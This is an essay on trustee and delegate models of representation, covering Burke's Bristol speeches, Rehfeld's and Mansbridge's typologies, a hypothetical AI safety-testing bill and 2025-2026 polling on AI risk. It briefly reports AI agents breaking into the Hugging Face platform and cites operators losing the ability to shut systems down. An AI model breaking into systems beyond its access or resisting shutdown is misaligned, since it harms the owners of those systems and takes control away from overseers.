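# Trustee and delegate representation in governing catastrophic AI risk

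## What are the trustee and delegate models, and why might AI risk set them against each other?

Trustee and delegate are the two standard models of how an elected representative should decide. A trustee follows their own judgement of the public good, even against voters' stated wishes, while a delegate does what constituents want, regardless of personal opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, the two models place incompatible demands on a representative, and a theory of representation has to address that conflict. Real politicians mix the two, and later theorists have drawn finer distinctions, but the two basic models are enough to state the problem.

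The trustee and delegate models visibly conflict only when officials and voters disagree, and catastrophic AI risk could cause such disagreement. That risk is the chance that advanced AI, through misuse, accident or loss of human control, causes deaths or damage on a very large and perhaps irreversible scale. For example, a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or operators could lose the ability to shut a system down. Policies to prevent such a disaster usually require sacrifices now to reduce the chance of an event that might never have happened anyway. An official may think those sacrifices worthwhile when voters do not, or the other way round.

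### Burke's quarrel with Bristol

The best-known defence of the trustee model comes from an argument between two men who had just won the same election. In 1774 Bristol was Britain's second city and port, with two seats in the House of Commons and about 5,000 voters, when many boroughs had only a handful. *Bristol and Burke* (1961), by the historian P. T. Underdown, describes how the city's radicals had tried to "instruct" their previous members to vote for the reform of Parliament. When this failed, they adopted their own candidate, the New York-born merchant Henry Cruger, who came first in the poll with 3,565 votes. Edmund Burke, an Irish-born politician of national reputation who had until then sat for a borough under a patron's control, won the other seat with 2,707. In his speech of thanks, Cruger told the crowd that voters were entitled to instruct their representatives, and that he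 would consider himself obliged to do as they directed.

Burke disagreed immediately. In *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he granted that voters' wishes ought to have "great weight" with their member, who should give up his rest and pleasures for his voters and always put their interest ahead of his own. But he said a representative owes voters both his hard work and his judgement, and "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to ..."

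Burke had two reasons for opposing binding instructions. The first concerns how people reach good decisions. He conceded that if government were simply a matter of will, the voters' will ought to win. But he held that making law is a matter of "reason and judgment, and not of inclination", and reasoning needs people who hear the evidence and answer one another. With binding instructions, the decision comes before the discussion, and the people who make it may be three hundred miles from the arguments. The second reason concerns whom a member serves. Burke thought of Parliament as the assembly of one nation with one interest, not a congress of ambassadors from rival places. So if Bristol wanted something plainly bad for the rest of the country, its member should be as unwilling as any other to promote it.

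Both reasons are open to attack. "One interest" is a lot to assume of a Parliament that was taxing American colonists who elected none of its members. The appeal to deliberation is weak when a member votes as his patron or party tells him. Burke's concession about will still matters, because it implies that voters should get their way wherever a decision comes down to what people want.

Burke added that he thought it hardly possible he and his voters would ever differ over instructions. But they disagreed sharply in 1778, when he backed relaxing the laws that kept Ireland out of much colonial trade. Bristol's merchants expected to lose by it, and their guild, the Society of Merchant Venturers, organised meetings, petitions, deputations and a circular letter to every city and borough in the kingdom. Burke stayed away from Bristol and wrote his critics letters about the moral issues.

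A dispute over debtors went differently. Creditors could keep a debtor in prison indefinitely, and in 1780 Burke supported a bill to give that power to judges. The city petitioned against it. By his own account, Burke presented the petition with a strong recommendation and asked the bill's sponsor to postpone it for a week so that he could deal with the objections. The week became a fortnight, riots broke out in London, and the bill died. Burke said he could not lament it enough if even one man had spent a year in prison as a result. The episode is a concrete example of giving voters' wishes "great weight", and it shows that a trustee's respect for voters can change what happens even when it does not change the trustee's mind.

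The riots were over Burke's third offence, his support for easing the penal laws against Catholics.

In August 1780 his supporters persuaded him to come back to Bristol, and on 6 September he defended all this at a meeting in the Guildhall. "I did not obey your instructions," he told them. He had "maintained your interest, against your opinions", and he had looked to "such opinions as you and I must have five years hence". This is a more interesting claim than the one from 1774, since it contains a prediction: voters will come round once they see how things turn out. On Ireland he could point to events. Parliament had backed away from a modest concession, some forty thousand Irishmen had armed themselves without the Crown's permission, and Parliament had then given up far more than anyone had first proposed. (This is a candidate's version of his own record, of course, though Underdown also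 has Parliament yielding in 1780 under threat of revolt.)

Burke defended the Catholics with a different argument, which did not depend on Bristol's gain. He said that voters had no power to commission him to wrong or oppress anybody, and that he would have held to this even if dislike of Catholics had been far more widespread than he believed. He therefore left two justifications for defying voters. They may be mistaken about their own good, or they may be asking for something that wrongs other people.

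Burke withdrew from the Bristol election on 9 September 1780, after a poor first day of polling. Voters were partly punishing him for his independence as a trustee, but Underdown mainly blames his failure to work with Cruger or build a joint election organisation with him. Burke had not visited Bristol for four years. The war with America had also made opposition look unpatriotic and had bankrupted several of his backers. In Underdown's view, Burke's positions on Ireland, the debtors and the Catholics only put the result beyond doubt. Cruger, who had promised to obey his constituents, lost heavily too, partly because Burke's supporters abstained. Burke then took a seat at Malton, a borough controlled by his party's leader, Lord Rockingham, where acting independently of voters was much less likely to lose him the seat.

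### Binding instructions and the free mandate

Cruger promised to follow voters' instructions. Some political systems have made this a rule, which lawyers call the imperative mandate, and let voters dismiss or recall representatives who break it. The practice dates from the Middle Ages. The French Constitution of 1791 banned it on the ground that each deputy represents the whole nation, but revolutionary assemblies in Paris briefly revived it in 1793, as did the Paris Commune of 1871.

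The opposite arrangement is the free mandate, and it is now the normal one in Europe. Under Article 38 of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), members of the national parliament represent the whole people and are "not bound by orders or instructions". Italy, France, Spain and Moldova are among the other countries whose constitutions rule out the imperative mandate, going by the list in the Venice Commission's *Report on the Recall of Mayors and Local Elected Representatives*. The Commission advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. In June 2009 the Venice Commission concluded that no European country practised the imperative mandate or recall. (It did, the same month, praise a draft constitution for Ukraine for dropping a "so-called imperative mandate", so the picture may have been a little less tidy than that.)

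The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE, 2016) treated members' mandates as free in law but warned that party discipline can amount to another kind of imperative mandate. A member who defies voters may therefore be following instructions from party whips rather than their own judgement.

The free mandate gives the vote to the representative, who may act as either a trustee or a delegate. A member of the German parliament, for example, breaks no rule by surveying the constituency before each vote and following the majority. The free mandate is therefore weaker than the trustee model written into law, though people sometimes equate the two. It does, however, leave voters with no means of enforcing their wishes between elections.

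Voters still have the next election, when they can judge officials by what they did and what came of it. This is called retrospective accountability. In his Guildhall speech, Burke laid out six years of his conduct for people who could end his career in the city. He thought he owed them this account. In 1783, speaking on the East India Company's misrule in India, he argued that all political power is a trust and that a trust is by its nature accountable, so a trustee in his sense is free to decide but must then answer for the decision.

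### A bill to delay the most capable models

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would bar developers from releasing their most capable AI models until independent testers have judged them safe. The drawbacks are certain and immediate. Companies must pay for the tests and delay their releases, perhaps for months, so customers, hospitals and laboratories get useful new tools later. The benefit is a smaller chance of catastrophe, but nobody can say with confidence how much smaller. The tests might catch a dangerous model, they might miss it, or there might be no dangerous model to catch.

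A delegate facing this bill has to find out what constituents want, which is harder than it sounds. On Ireland, Burke heard largely from an organised guild of merchants, and even Bristol's 5,000 voters were only a part of the city. On the testing bill, a delegate would probably hear from AI companies and safety campaigners well before most constituents had an opinion. A delegate who does learn the voters' present preferences, meaning what they now say they want or would vote for, must follow them. If voters oppose the bill, the delegate votes against it, even while privately convinced that it would save lives.

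A trustee starts from voters' interests, including any that voters have not noticed or do not yet believe they have. The trustee hears the evidence on what AI models can do and whether the tests work. Voters' opposition still matters as evidence of the bill's drawbacks, since people who use AI at work know better than a legislator what a delay would do to them. It may also be a reason to change the bill or postpone it for two weeks. But if the trustee still thinks the bill's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, the trustee votes for it.

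The trustee and delegate models lead to the same vote when voters and the official agree about the bill, whether they support or oppose it. The choice of model only matters when they disagree, and either side may be the one that wants the bill. If frightened voters demand it but the official has concluded that the tests are worthless, a delegate would vote to delay the release of AI models and a trustee would vote to allow it. How much safety the trustee model provides therefore depends on the trustee.

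Suppose, to use invented figures, that the bill costs the country $10 billion a year and that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, setting aside the awkwardness of putting deaths into dollars. The bill breaks even if each year of testing lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand. An official who believes testing lowers it by one in 200 will value the testing at $50 billion a year and vote yes. Voters who believe the reduction is one in 10,000 will value it at $1 billion and want the bill dropped. The two sides disagree about a probability, without either being selfish or short-sighted, and there is no long record of past catastrophes from which to estimate that probability.

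Now let the voters accept the official's figure of one in 200, but suppose that the catastrophe lies ten years off and that they count a loss at that distance as a tenth of a loss today. The benefit shrinks to $5 billion and they are against the bill again. (Whether real voters think this way about AI is a question for polling.)

Burke's case for judgement fits the dispute over probability rather well, because that is a question of evidence, and a legislator who has spent weeks on it and questioned the experts may well have the better estimate. It fits the dispute over the ten years much less well. How much to give up now for safety later looks largely like a matter of inclination, and Burke had said that voters' wishes ought to prevail on matters of will. A trustee could reply that the same voters will wish in ten years that they had made the sacrifice, or that the danger also falls on people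 who have no vote in the district, which is closer to what Burke argued about the Catholics. Either reply might be good, but neither rests on the trustee having heard evidence that voters have not. Burke's argument does not justify an official in using that advantage to settle a question about what people value.

AI regulation can also raise a version of the Irish trade problem. If a district has a large AI company, its voters bear an outsized share of the cost of a safety bill, while everyone benefits from the added safety. Those voters could be right about their own interests and still oppose a bill that is good for the country. A trustee who votes for it can't claim to know their interests better than they do, and has to argue instead that a member serves the whole nation.

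A decision has democratic legitimacy when citizens, including those who disagree with it, have reason to accept it as made with their authority. A free mandate makes the trustee's vote lawful, but people may still feel that someone has overruled them. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, wanted representatives to be free to act on their understanding of people's interests, and people to be free to judge them by their own preferences. Her test for a representative who goes against constituents was the quality of the reasons given. The test is sensible, but she never properly explained how anyone is to identify people's interests, and that gap matters for AI. Burke could at least point to Ireland two years later to support his judgment. If the testing bill passes and no catastrophe follows, the voters who opposed it will have borne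 the burden with no obvious way to tell whether it protected them or only delayed some software.

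## Is the choice only between two kinds of representative?

Two legislators can both follow their constituents in voting against the testing bill, one because she trusts them to know what is best and the other because he thinks they are wrong but fears losing his seat. Both look like delegates. Andrew Rehfeld, in *Representation Rethought* (2009), argued that "trustee" and "delegate" each combine three distinct choices, and that treating them separately gives eight types of representative instead of two.

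Representatives face three separate choices. They may aim at the good of the whole country or of a part of it, usually their district. They may rely on their own judgement of what that good requires, or on their constituents' judgement. And they may respond strongly or weakly to sanctions, meaning rewards and penalties such as keeping or losing office. The familiar trustee aims at the good of the whole, relies on their own judgement and takes little notice of sanctions, while the familiar delegate does the opposite on all three. But the choices can be combined in other ways. Even Burke combined a delegate's aim with a trustee's judgement when he told Bristol that he had served the city's own interest against its opinions.

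Judgement and responsiveness are the easiest to confuse. In the last term before retirement, when constituents can no longer punish a representative, one who followed them out of respect for their judgement will still do so, but one who followed them out of fear has no reason to continue.

Suppose the testing bill comes before a legislator whose district has a large AI company. The legislator has studied the evidence and thinks the bill is good for the country but bad for the district, which would lose jobs. Most constituents think it is bad for both, because they doubt that the tests work, and enough of them feel strongly about it to unseat the legislator.

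| Aims at the good of | Relies on the judgement of | Response to sanctions | Vote on the bill, and what might change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country | The representative | Weak | For, even at the cost of the seat. Evidence that the tests fail would change it. |
| The country | The representative | Strong | Against, while thinking the bill right. A safer seat would change it. |
| The country | Constituents | Weak | Against, out of respect for their view. Constituents coming to trust the tests would change it. |
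| The country | Constituents | Strong | Against. Constituents coming to trust the tests would change it, and so might a threat from the party. |
| The district | The representative | Weak | Against. Something to make up for the lost jobs would change it, but a swing in local opinion would not. |
| The district | The representative | Strong | Against. A swing in local opinion would change it, but new jobs would not unless they also won over constituents. |
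| The district | Constituents | Weak | Against, out of respect for their view. Constituents deciding that the bill helps the district would change it. |
| The district | Constituents | Strong | Against. Constituents deciding that the bill helps the district would change it, and so might a threat from the party. |

Seven of the eight vote the same way, so constituents could not tell from a voting record which type they had elected. The types differ in what would change their vote. One legislator wants what is good for the country, relies on their own judgement and fears losing the seat. Better evidence about the tests would not change this person's vote, because they already think the bill is right, but a larger winning margin at the last election might have. Another has the same aim but defers to constituents out of respect. A safe seat would make no difference to that legislator's vote,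 so campaigners would have to convince the public that the tests work.

A legislator who looks after the district by their own lights, and is not much worried about the seat, would want something in return for the lost jobs, perhaps a testing centre, and would take it even if most locals still hated the bill. Only the trustee of the Burkean kind votes for the bill as it stands, and that legislator would switch on learning that the tests routinely miss dangerous models. (These are ideal types, as Rehfeld calls them, and real officials will fall somewhere in between.)

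For AI risk, it helps to further divide the question of whose judgement a representative follows, using Burke's distinction between reason and inclination. A representative could judge for themselves how likely the tests are to catch a dangerous model, and let constituents decide how much to give up for safety. A single label for whose judgement they followed would hide that they had done both.

### Instructing a representative to use their own judgement

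Rehfeld treats who holds authority as separate from all three choices, unlike the usual account, in which only the delegate takes orders. Voters who have the authority to decide can use it to tell their representative to think independently, much as a patient can tell a surgeon to do whatever looks best once the operation is under way. Conversely, the member of the German parliament who surveys the constituency and follows the majority has full authority over the vote and uses it to adopt other people's judgement.

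The obvious objection to a trustee who decides AI policy, that nobody asked them to overrule the public, is much weaker if voters did ask.

Such an instruction might start as a campaign promise. A candidate says they do not yet know how they will vote on the testing bill. If elected, they will read the testers' confidential reports, question people who think the tests are worthless, and vote according to their conclusions, even if district polls go the other way. They will also publish their reasons. If a majority elects the candidate on that promise, a later vote for the bill carries out the voters' instruction, even if most constituents oppose the bill by then.

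A more exact version would let voters decide how much avoiding a catastrophe is worth and leave the representative to judge how much the tests would reduce the risk. With the invented figures used earlier, the bill is worth its $10 billion a year if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least one in a thousand. The candidate could put that trade-off to voters and promise to support the bill only if the evidence shows a reduction of at least that size. Once elected, the candidate would vote for the bill if they estimated a reduction of one in 200 and against it if they estimated one in 10,000.

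Campaign groups tend to ask candidates for something other than independent judgement. In October 2026 the group Guardrails Action warned politicians in a letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to AI safety regulations, as Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. Even if the regulations are good, this threat pushes candidates to accept a conclusion the group has already chosen, and makes them more responsive to sanctions. To ask for independent judgement, the group would have had to demand that candidates hear the evidence and explain their decisions, and promise not to punish them for what they decided.

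The instructed trustee model has problems too. Elections settle many issues at once, so some of the winner's supporters will have voted on taxes without noticing the promise about AI. People who backed the loser gave no instruction. It would therefore be an exaggeration to say that the whole district told the winner what to do about AI, though the same is true of every other campaign promise.

A harder problem arises when voters change their minds. Suppose they elect the candidate in November, and by March two-thirds of them are demanding a vote against the bill. If they still hold the authority, the newer order presumably replaces the older one, and the representative loses their independence at the first serious disagreement, when it was supposed to be useful. If the older order stands, voters have bound themselves in advance. People sometimes want this, as when someone gives a friend their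 car keys before a party so that the friend can refuse to return them later. The representative has a better claim to refuse the new order if they named this situation during the campaign and voters chose them anyway. A general request for trust would support that claim much less.

### Mansbridge's four forms

In *Rethinking Representation*, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge (2003) drew on political scientists' findings about how representatives behave to describe four forms of representation: promissory, anticipatory, gyroscopic and surrogate. Each form settles some of Rehfeld's three choices and leaves others open.

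In promissory representation, candidates make promises and voters judge them by whether they keep those promises. Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, added AI to his policy agenda three weeks before the November 2026 election. *AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026) introduced the campaign's plan by describing several AI security breaches, chiefly the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A campaign platform like this mostly settles whose judgement to follow, because voters approve a course of action at the election and the winner carries it out. It usually settles responsiveness too, since the threat of losing office enforces the promise, although a scrupulous person would need no threat. It leaves aims open, because a candidate can promise to serve the country or only the district. The instructed trustee is an unusual case of promissory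 representation, because they promise a way of deciding rather than a particular decision.

Anticipatory representatives do what they think voters will reward at the next election, whatever they promised at the last one. This makes them strongly responsive, but they have to guess the judgement of future voters. The definition again leaves their aims open. Colvin (2026), in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*, described Democrats who sensed a political opening as public anxiety about AI grew. That September Gavin Newsom, the governor of California and a likely presidential candidate, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. If he was thinking of 2028, he was anticipating voters across the whole country, most of whom had never been able to vote for him. But he may just have thought the law was a good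 idea, and we can't tell his motive from the signature alone.

Anticipatory representation complicates the idea of a delegate. Suppose voters oppose the testing bill today, but an official expects them to be furious in two years if there has been an accident and no testing. As an anticipatory representative, the official votes for the bill despite voters' present preferences, without any particular concern for their interests. A trustee would vote the same way, but this official's vote depends entirely on a forecast of public opinion.

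Gyroscopic representatives take their direction from their own principles and experience, as a spinning gyroscope holds its direction when pushed. They rely on their own judgement and respond weakly to sanctions, but their aims can vary. In *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins* (2005), Mansbridge allowed that a gyroscopic representative might care only about benefits for one group, although she thought the public-spirited kind was by far the most common. A trustee is therefore one kind of gyroscopic representative, and a legislator who has always believed in helping the local AI company is another.

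A surrogate representative acts for people outside the district. Their aims therefore extend beyond the people who elected them, but they may serve everyone or only a scattered group. They may also rely on their own judgement or defer to someone else's. Their responsiveness to the people they act for is unusual, because those people have no vote in the district and so lack the usual sanction of voting the representative out.

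Money can partly replace a vote. In October 2026 Guardrails Alliance began a campaign in competitive districts against candidates of both parties who had the AI industry's backing, according to Curi (2026) in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*. The Alliance is a super PAC, a committee that may spend without limit on US elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that another political committee, Tomorrow Together, which backs candidates who want AI and data centres regulated, won all six races in which it spent money that November. They also thought it unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional results, and a committee can do well by choosing races that its candidates would have won anyway. Such spending gives people worried about AI some influence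 over legislators they cannot vote for, but AI companies can buy the same kind of influence. Because this influence goes to those with money, it is a poor substitute for a vote.

According to Mansbridge, none of the three newer forms meets the standard of accountability that theorists had developed for promises, in which one set of voters checks whether one representative kept their word. She proposed judging the newer forms by how the whole system works. For surrogate representation, one might ask whether any legislators speak for people who fear an AI catastrophe, and whether the number who do reflects how many people share that fear. A voter whose own representative ignores the subject could still be reasonably well represented by others.

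### Choosing someone who already agrees

Mansbridge replied two years after Rehfeld's article criticised her scheme. *Clarifying the Concept of Representation* (Mansbridge, 2011) suggested replacing the trustee with a "selection model", in which voters choose a representative who already shares their aims and then monitor that person only lightly. She used nearly Rehfeld's own terms for two of his choices, describing such representatives as relatively self-reliant in judgement and relatively unresponsive to sanctions.

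Mansbridge had laid the groundwork for this argument in 2005. The standard theory, which she calls the sanctions model, assumes that representatives want something different from what voters want and must be threatened into complying. Her selection model applies when representatives want, for their own reasons, roughly what voters want, and voters have good information about those reasons or about a past record that reveals them. Choosing well then takes less effort than monitoring. Mansbridge compares this to picking a racehorse that wants to run instead of relying on the whip.

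She objects to the word "trustee" because it implies hierarchy. A financial trustee often manages money for people judged unfit to handle it themselves, and Burke did not present himself as just like the electors of Bristol. Under the selection model, a representative may be very like the voters. The voters exercise power by putting this person into the legislature, which changes what the legislature does, and they may have no wish to change what the representative does.

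She also thinks that sanctions can damage good representatives. She describes an experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci in which people solved puzzles over three sessions, and some of them were paid in the second. In the third, with the experimenter out of the room, those who had been paid solved fewer puzzles than those who had not. The payment seemed to have taken away their pleasure in the task. This is suggestive at best, because legislating is quite different from solving puzzles and the threat of losing an election is not a payment. Mansbridge would keep elections and some monitoring, much of it triggered by complaints from citizens and interest groups, and would have representatives explain their decisions to voters and listen to their responses.

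The selection model looks promising for AI policy. Mansbridge (2008) argues in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* that selection is efficient when representatives are hard to monitor, must act flexibly and face decisions that nobody can predict. A legislator elected this year may have to vote on AI models that do not exist yet, perhaps using confidential test results, and campaign promises could be out of date within months. Mansbridge adds that gyroscopic representatives often care about the long term for its own sake, which would help with a policy whose benefits come late, though she gives no figures for how often they do.

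Her conditions are harder to meet. Few politicians have much of a record on catastrophic AI risk, and when many of them discover the subject in the same season it is difficult to tell who means it. "Sharing voters' aims" is also vaguer than it sounds. A voter and a candidate may both want to prevent a catastrophe while differing tenfold over what they would pay to do so. (Shared views may not be strictly necessary: a formal model in *Delegates or trustees?* (2009) implies that voters who care most about competence can reward a trustee whose ideology differs from theirs.)

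Evidence from American state legislatures supports the selection model as a description of what happens. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, compared 4,192 votes by legislators in ten states on 33 laws with referendum results from their districts. Legislators agreed with the district's majority 66% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Their own ideology explained most of their votes, and constituents' opinion came second. Matsusaka found no reliable connection between agreement and competitive elections, term limits, media attention or party pressure.

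The party whip therefore seems to have little effect. But if voters were good at picking representatives who shared their aims, the figure would probably be well above 66%. Laws that reach a referendum are probably more contentious than most, so the figure for everyday bills may be different.

Another objection is that choosing good people may not be enough. *Measuring representation*, a chapter answering Mansbridge, notes that the selection model treats representation as mainly a matter of getting the right people with the right motives into politics. A well-meaning legislator still has to learn about AI from somebody, and much of the expertise is in the companies the testing bill would regulate.

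The selection model also leaves the original conflict unresolved in the worst cases. If voters and their representative agreed about AI in November but disagree by March, a gyroscopic representative carries on in the old direction, just as a trustee would, until voters can choose a replacement at the next election. Mansbridge wants representatives to be easy to replace, so she objects to the advantages that incumbents enjoy.

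### What Mansbridge and Rehfeld still dispute

In *The Concepts of Representation*, Rehfeld (2011) answered that their main disagreements were about concepts. He traced them to the habit of treating representation as one highly complicated idea, which he associated with Pitkin, and preferred to use several simpler ones.

Mansbridge and Rehfeld differ over whether to describe one side of the relationship or both. Mansbridge wants to study representatives and constituents together, along with the larger system around them. Rehfeld would let "promissory" describe only one side, such as what the representative is doing. On this view, a candidate who promises to support the testing bill and then does so has acted in a promissory way, even if nobody in the district heard the promise. The label does not settle whether voters were well served. He also argues against building standards of good representation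 into the labels, because that makes them less useful for sorting cases.

Another dispute is about whether to keep types of representative that researchers haven't found in practice. Rehfeld would keep them, and he rejects the view that concepts should follow the patterns researchers observe. His position seems the stronger one for AI policy. Candidates who ask voters to instruct them to use their own judgment on AI safety may be very rare, but voters can't consider whether they want such a candidate until somebody has described the possibility.

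Most of Mansbridge's examples come from democracies, and Rehfeld also wants concepts that work outside them. An envoy who negotiates an AI treaty for an unelected government also represents a country. One can ask whose good the envoy aims at, whose judgement they follow and what happens to them if they displease the people at home, without assuming that voters chose them.

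## Do voters discount the danger from AI?

Overriding voters on the testing bill is easiest to defend if they care too little about a danger that may be years away. People who believe this about voters often say that they "discount" the danger, but the word can describe at least four different states of mind.

The invented figures used earlier included two of them. The voter who counts a loss ten years away as a tenth of a loss today is impatient, and the one who thinks testing barely lowers the risk disbelieves the danger. A third voter may accept the official's estimate that good testing is worth $50 billion a year but give the government only a one-in-ten chance of running the tests competently. The expected benefit is then $5 billion, half of what the bill costs, so this voter opposes it too. A fourth voter agrees with the official about everything and hopes the bill passes, but will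 choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

Evidence might persuade the disbeliever, and if it doesn't, Burke's case for relying on the official's judgement applies. The impatient voter disagrees about values, so the official might do better with a version of the bill that brings benefits sooner, perhaps with tests that also catch models useful for fraud. The voter who doubts the government may be right, and the natural response is to redesign the bill so that companies don't choose their own testers and anyone can read the results. The official doesn't need to overrule the neighbour who is worried about groceries.

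### Belief in the danger

Outright disbelief in the danger seems uncommon, at least in the United States, where most of the recent polling took place. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. The pollsters questioned 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news at the time, which may have raised concern. The same month, CBS News found in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

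A year earlier, the advocacy group Demand Progress had asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used dangerously "in the next few years", for instance to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail people. In its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The examples are frightening and it is easy to agree that something "could" happen, so I would not rely on the exact numbers.

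People can be concerned about something without expecting it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented a poll by the magazine The Argument in which 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. That is far below 73%, but the testing bill can be worth its cost even if a catastrophe is unlikely, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that will probably never burn.

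Officials who consult experts may end up no more worried than their constituents. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and harm of 18 scenarios, from biased algorithms to the collapse of civilisation. Voters gave higher ratings than experts on both measures. They also rated the existential scenarios as more likely, and more of them wanted AI development slowed. Both groups rated the existential scenarios as less likely than the economic and ethical ones but more harmful.

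The researchers could not tell whether voters were alarmist or experts complacent. The experts had published at the main machine-learning conferences and may have reasons to think well of their own field, and only 120 of the 8,000 emailed agreed to take part. Expert opinion may also have changed a lot since 2024. Still, the survey gives reason to doubt that a trustee's better information must favour more caution than voters want.

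### Support for slowing down

Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. This policy is close to the testing bill. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development in the United States, 30% chose stopping work on powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down.

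Other pollsters found similar views. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats, and only 8% said too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had already found 63% saying "too quickly" in February, so September's news can't explain all of this concern.

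Support for a complete stop depends more on how the question is asked. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on its development until it is proved safe, about twice the 30% in Quinnipiac's poll. Most of the difference probably comes from the format, since Quinnipiac's respondents could choose "slow down" instead. A delegate who wanted to follow voters on a pause would have trouble knowing which figure to use.

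The 86% figure also has a weakness. Quinnipiac's wording presents slower development as a drawback to accept in return for safety, but if most adults think AI is moving too quickly, many will see a slowdown as a benefit. Fox News posed a harder choice in December 2025, between a careful approach to manage AI's risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters preferred the careful approach. But that question doesn't mention money either. The testing bill's hypothetical $10 billion a year would come to about $30 for each American, and these polls don't show how many supporters would be willing to pay that, or $300.

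A survey experiment could test whether voters discount the danger from AI. Researchers would show each respondent a safety policy and randomly vary its cost to the household, how much it lowers the risk, when the danger would arrive and who runs the tests. Comparing the answers would show which of these factors affect support. The 2025 and 2026 polls described here included no costs in their questions, so they are good evidence of the direction of policy voters favour but very weak evidence of how much they would pay for it.

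### Why AI can matter to 56% of voters or to 1%

An official might be able to ignore those preferences without losing votes, depending on the issue's salience, which is how much it weighs in a person's vote, not how worried they say they are. Pollsters tried several ways of measuring the salience of AI in 2026, and their results range from 1% to 56%.

The highest figure comes from the NBC exit poll at the November midterms (Gage 2026, *The AI factions*). The lowest comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, whose founder Brent Buchanan said AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

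| Who answered | What they said about AI | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters at the November midterms | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% | Hiscott and Hendrycks |
| 1,119 adults, 8–12 October | It was among the most important issues in their vote | 35% | EconoTimes |
| 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June | It was one of their two top issues | 6% | Jain |
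| Cygnal's respondents, after the election | It was what drove their vote | 1% | Mills |

The share falls when people have to choose between issues. In the exit poll, voters could call any number of things a major factor, and more of them named corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but American networks have usually shared an exit poll, so this may well be the same finding. In AP-NORC's October survey, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living and 35% AI.

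Asking voters to name a single top issue leaves little room for AI. The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters at the 2026 midterms (Sanders, Lodhi and Yoo, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). About four in ten called the economy the most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026).

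In The Argument's poll, expecting AI to cause human extinction seems to have had almost no effect on whether voters ranked AI among their top two issues. Extinction from AI was likely in the view of 27% of voters, and a quarter of all voters held that view but left AI out of their top two. That leaves only about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. They make up roughly 7% of those who expect extinction, compared with 6% of voters in general who ranked AI that high, and rounding could account for the difference.

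Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives, after which opinion can move quickly. He compares this with the end of the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, which was unpopular in advance but hurt Republicans far more once it happened. In the same discussion, his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI salient. If that crisis were an irreversible catastrophe, public concern would come too late to prevent it.

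A less gloomy explanation is that voters saw no difference between the parties on AI. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Someone who thinks both candidates would handle AI equally badly can sensibly vote on another issue, however frightened they are. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, was resigned for a similar reason, telling the Associated Press in an interview about the poll, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Low salience therefore doesn't prove that voters care little about safety.

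A legislator who follows constituents out of respect for their judgement will support the testing bill because they want it. One who follows them out of fear will notice that hardly anyone will base their vote on it, and may listen instead to AI companies, which care a great deal about the bill. Neither would defy the public by passing it, but the fearful legislator can also let it die with little risk of losing votes.

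### Jobs and data centres

The exit poll's 56% also combines AI with data centres, which voters can oppose for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Quinnipiac found 72% opposed to an AI data centre in their community. People worry about electricity bills, water and the local environment. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". When told that data centres keep satellite navigation and Netflix running, some replied that those already seemed to work fine.

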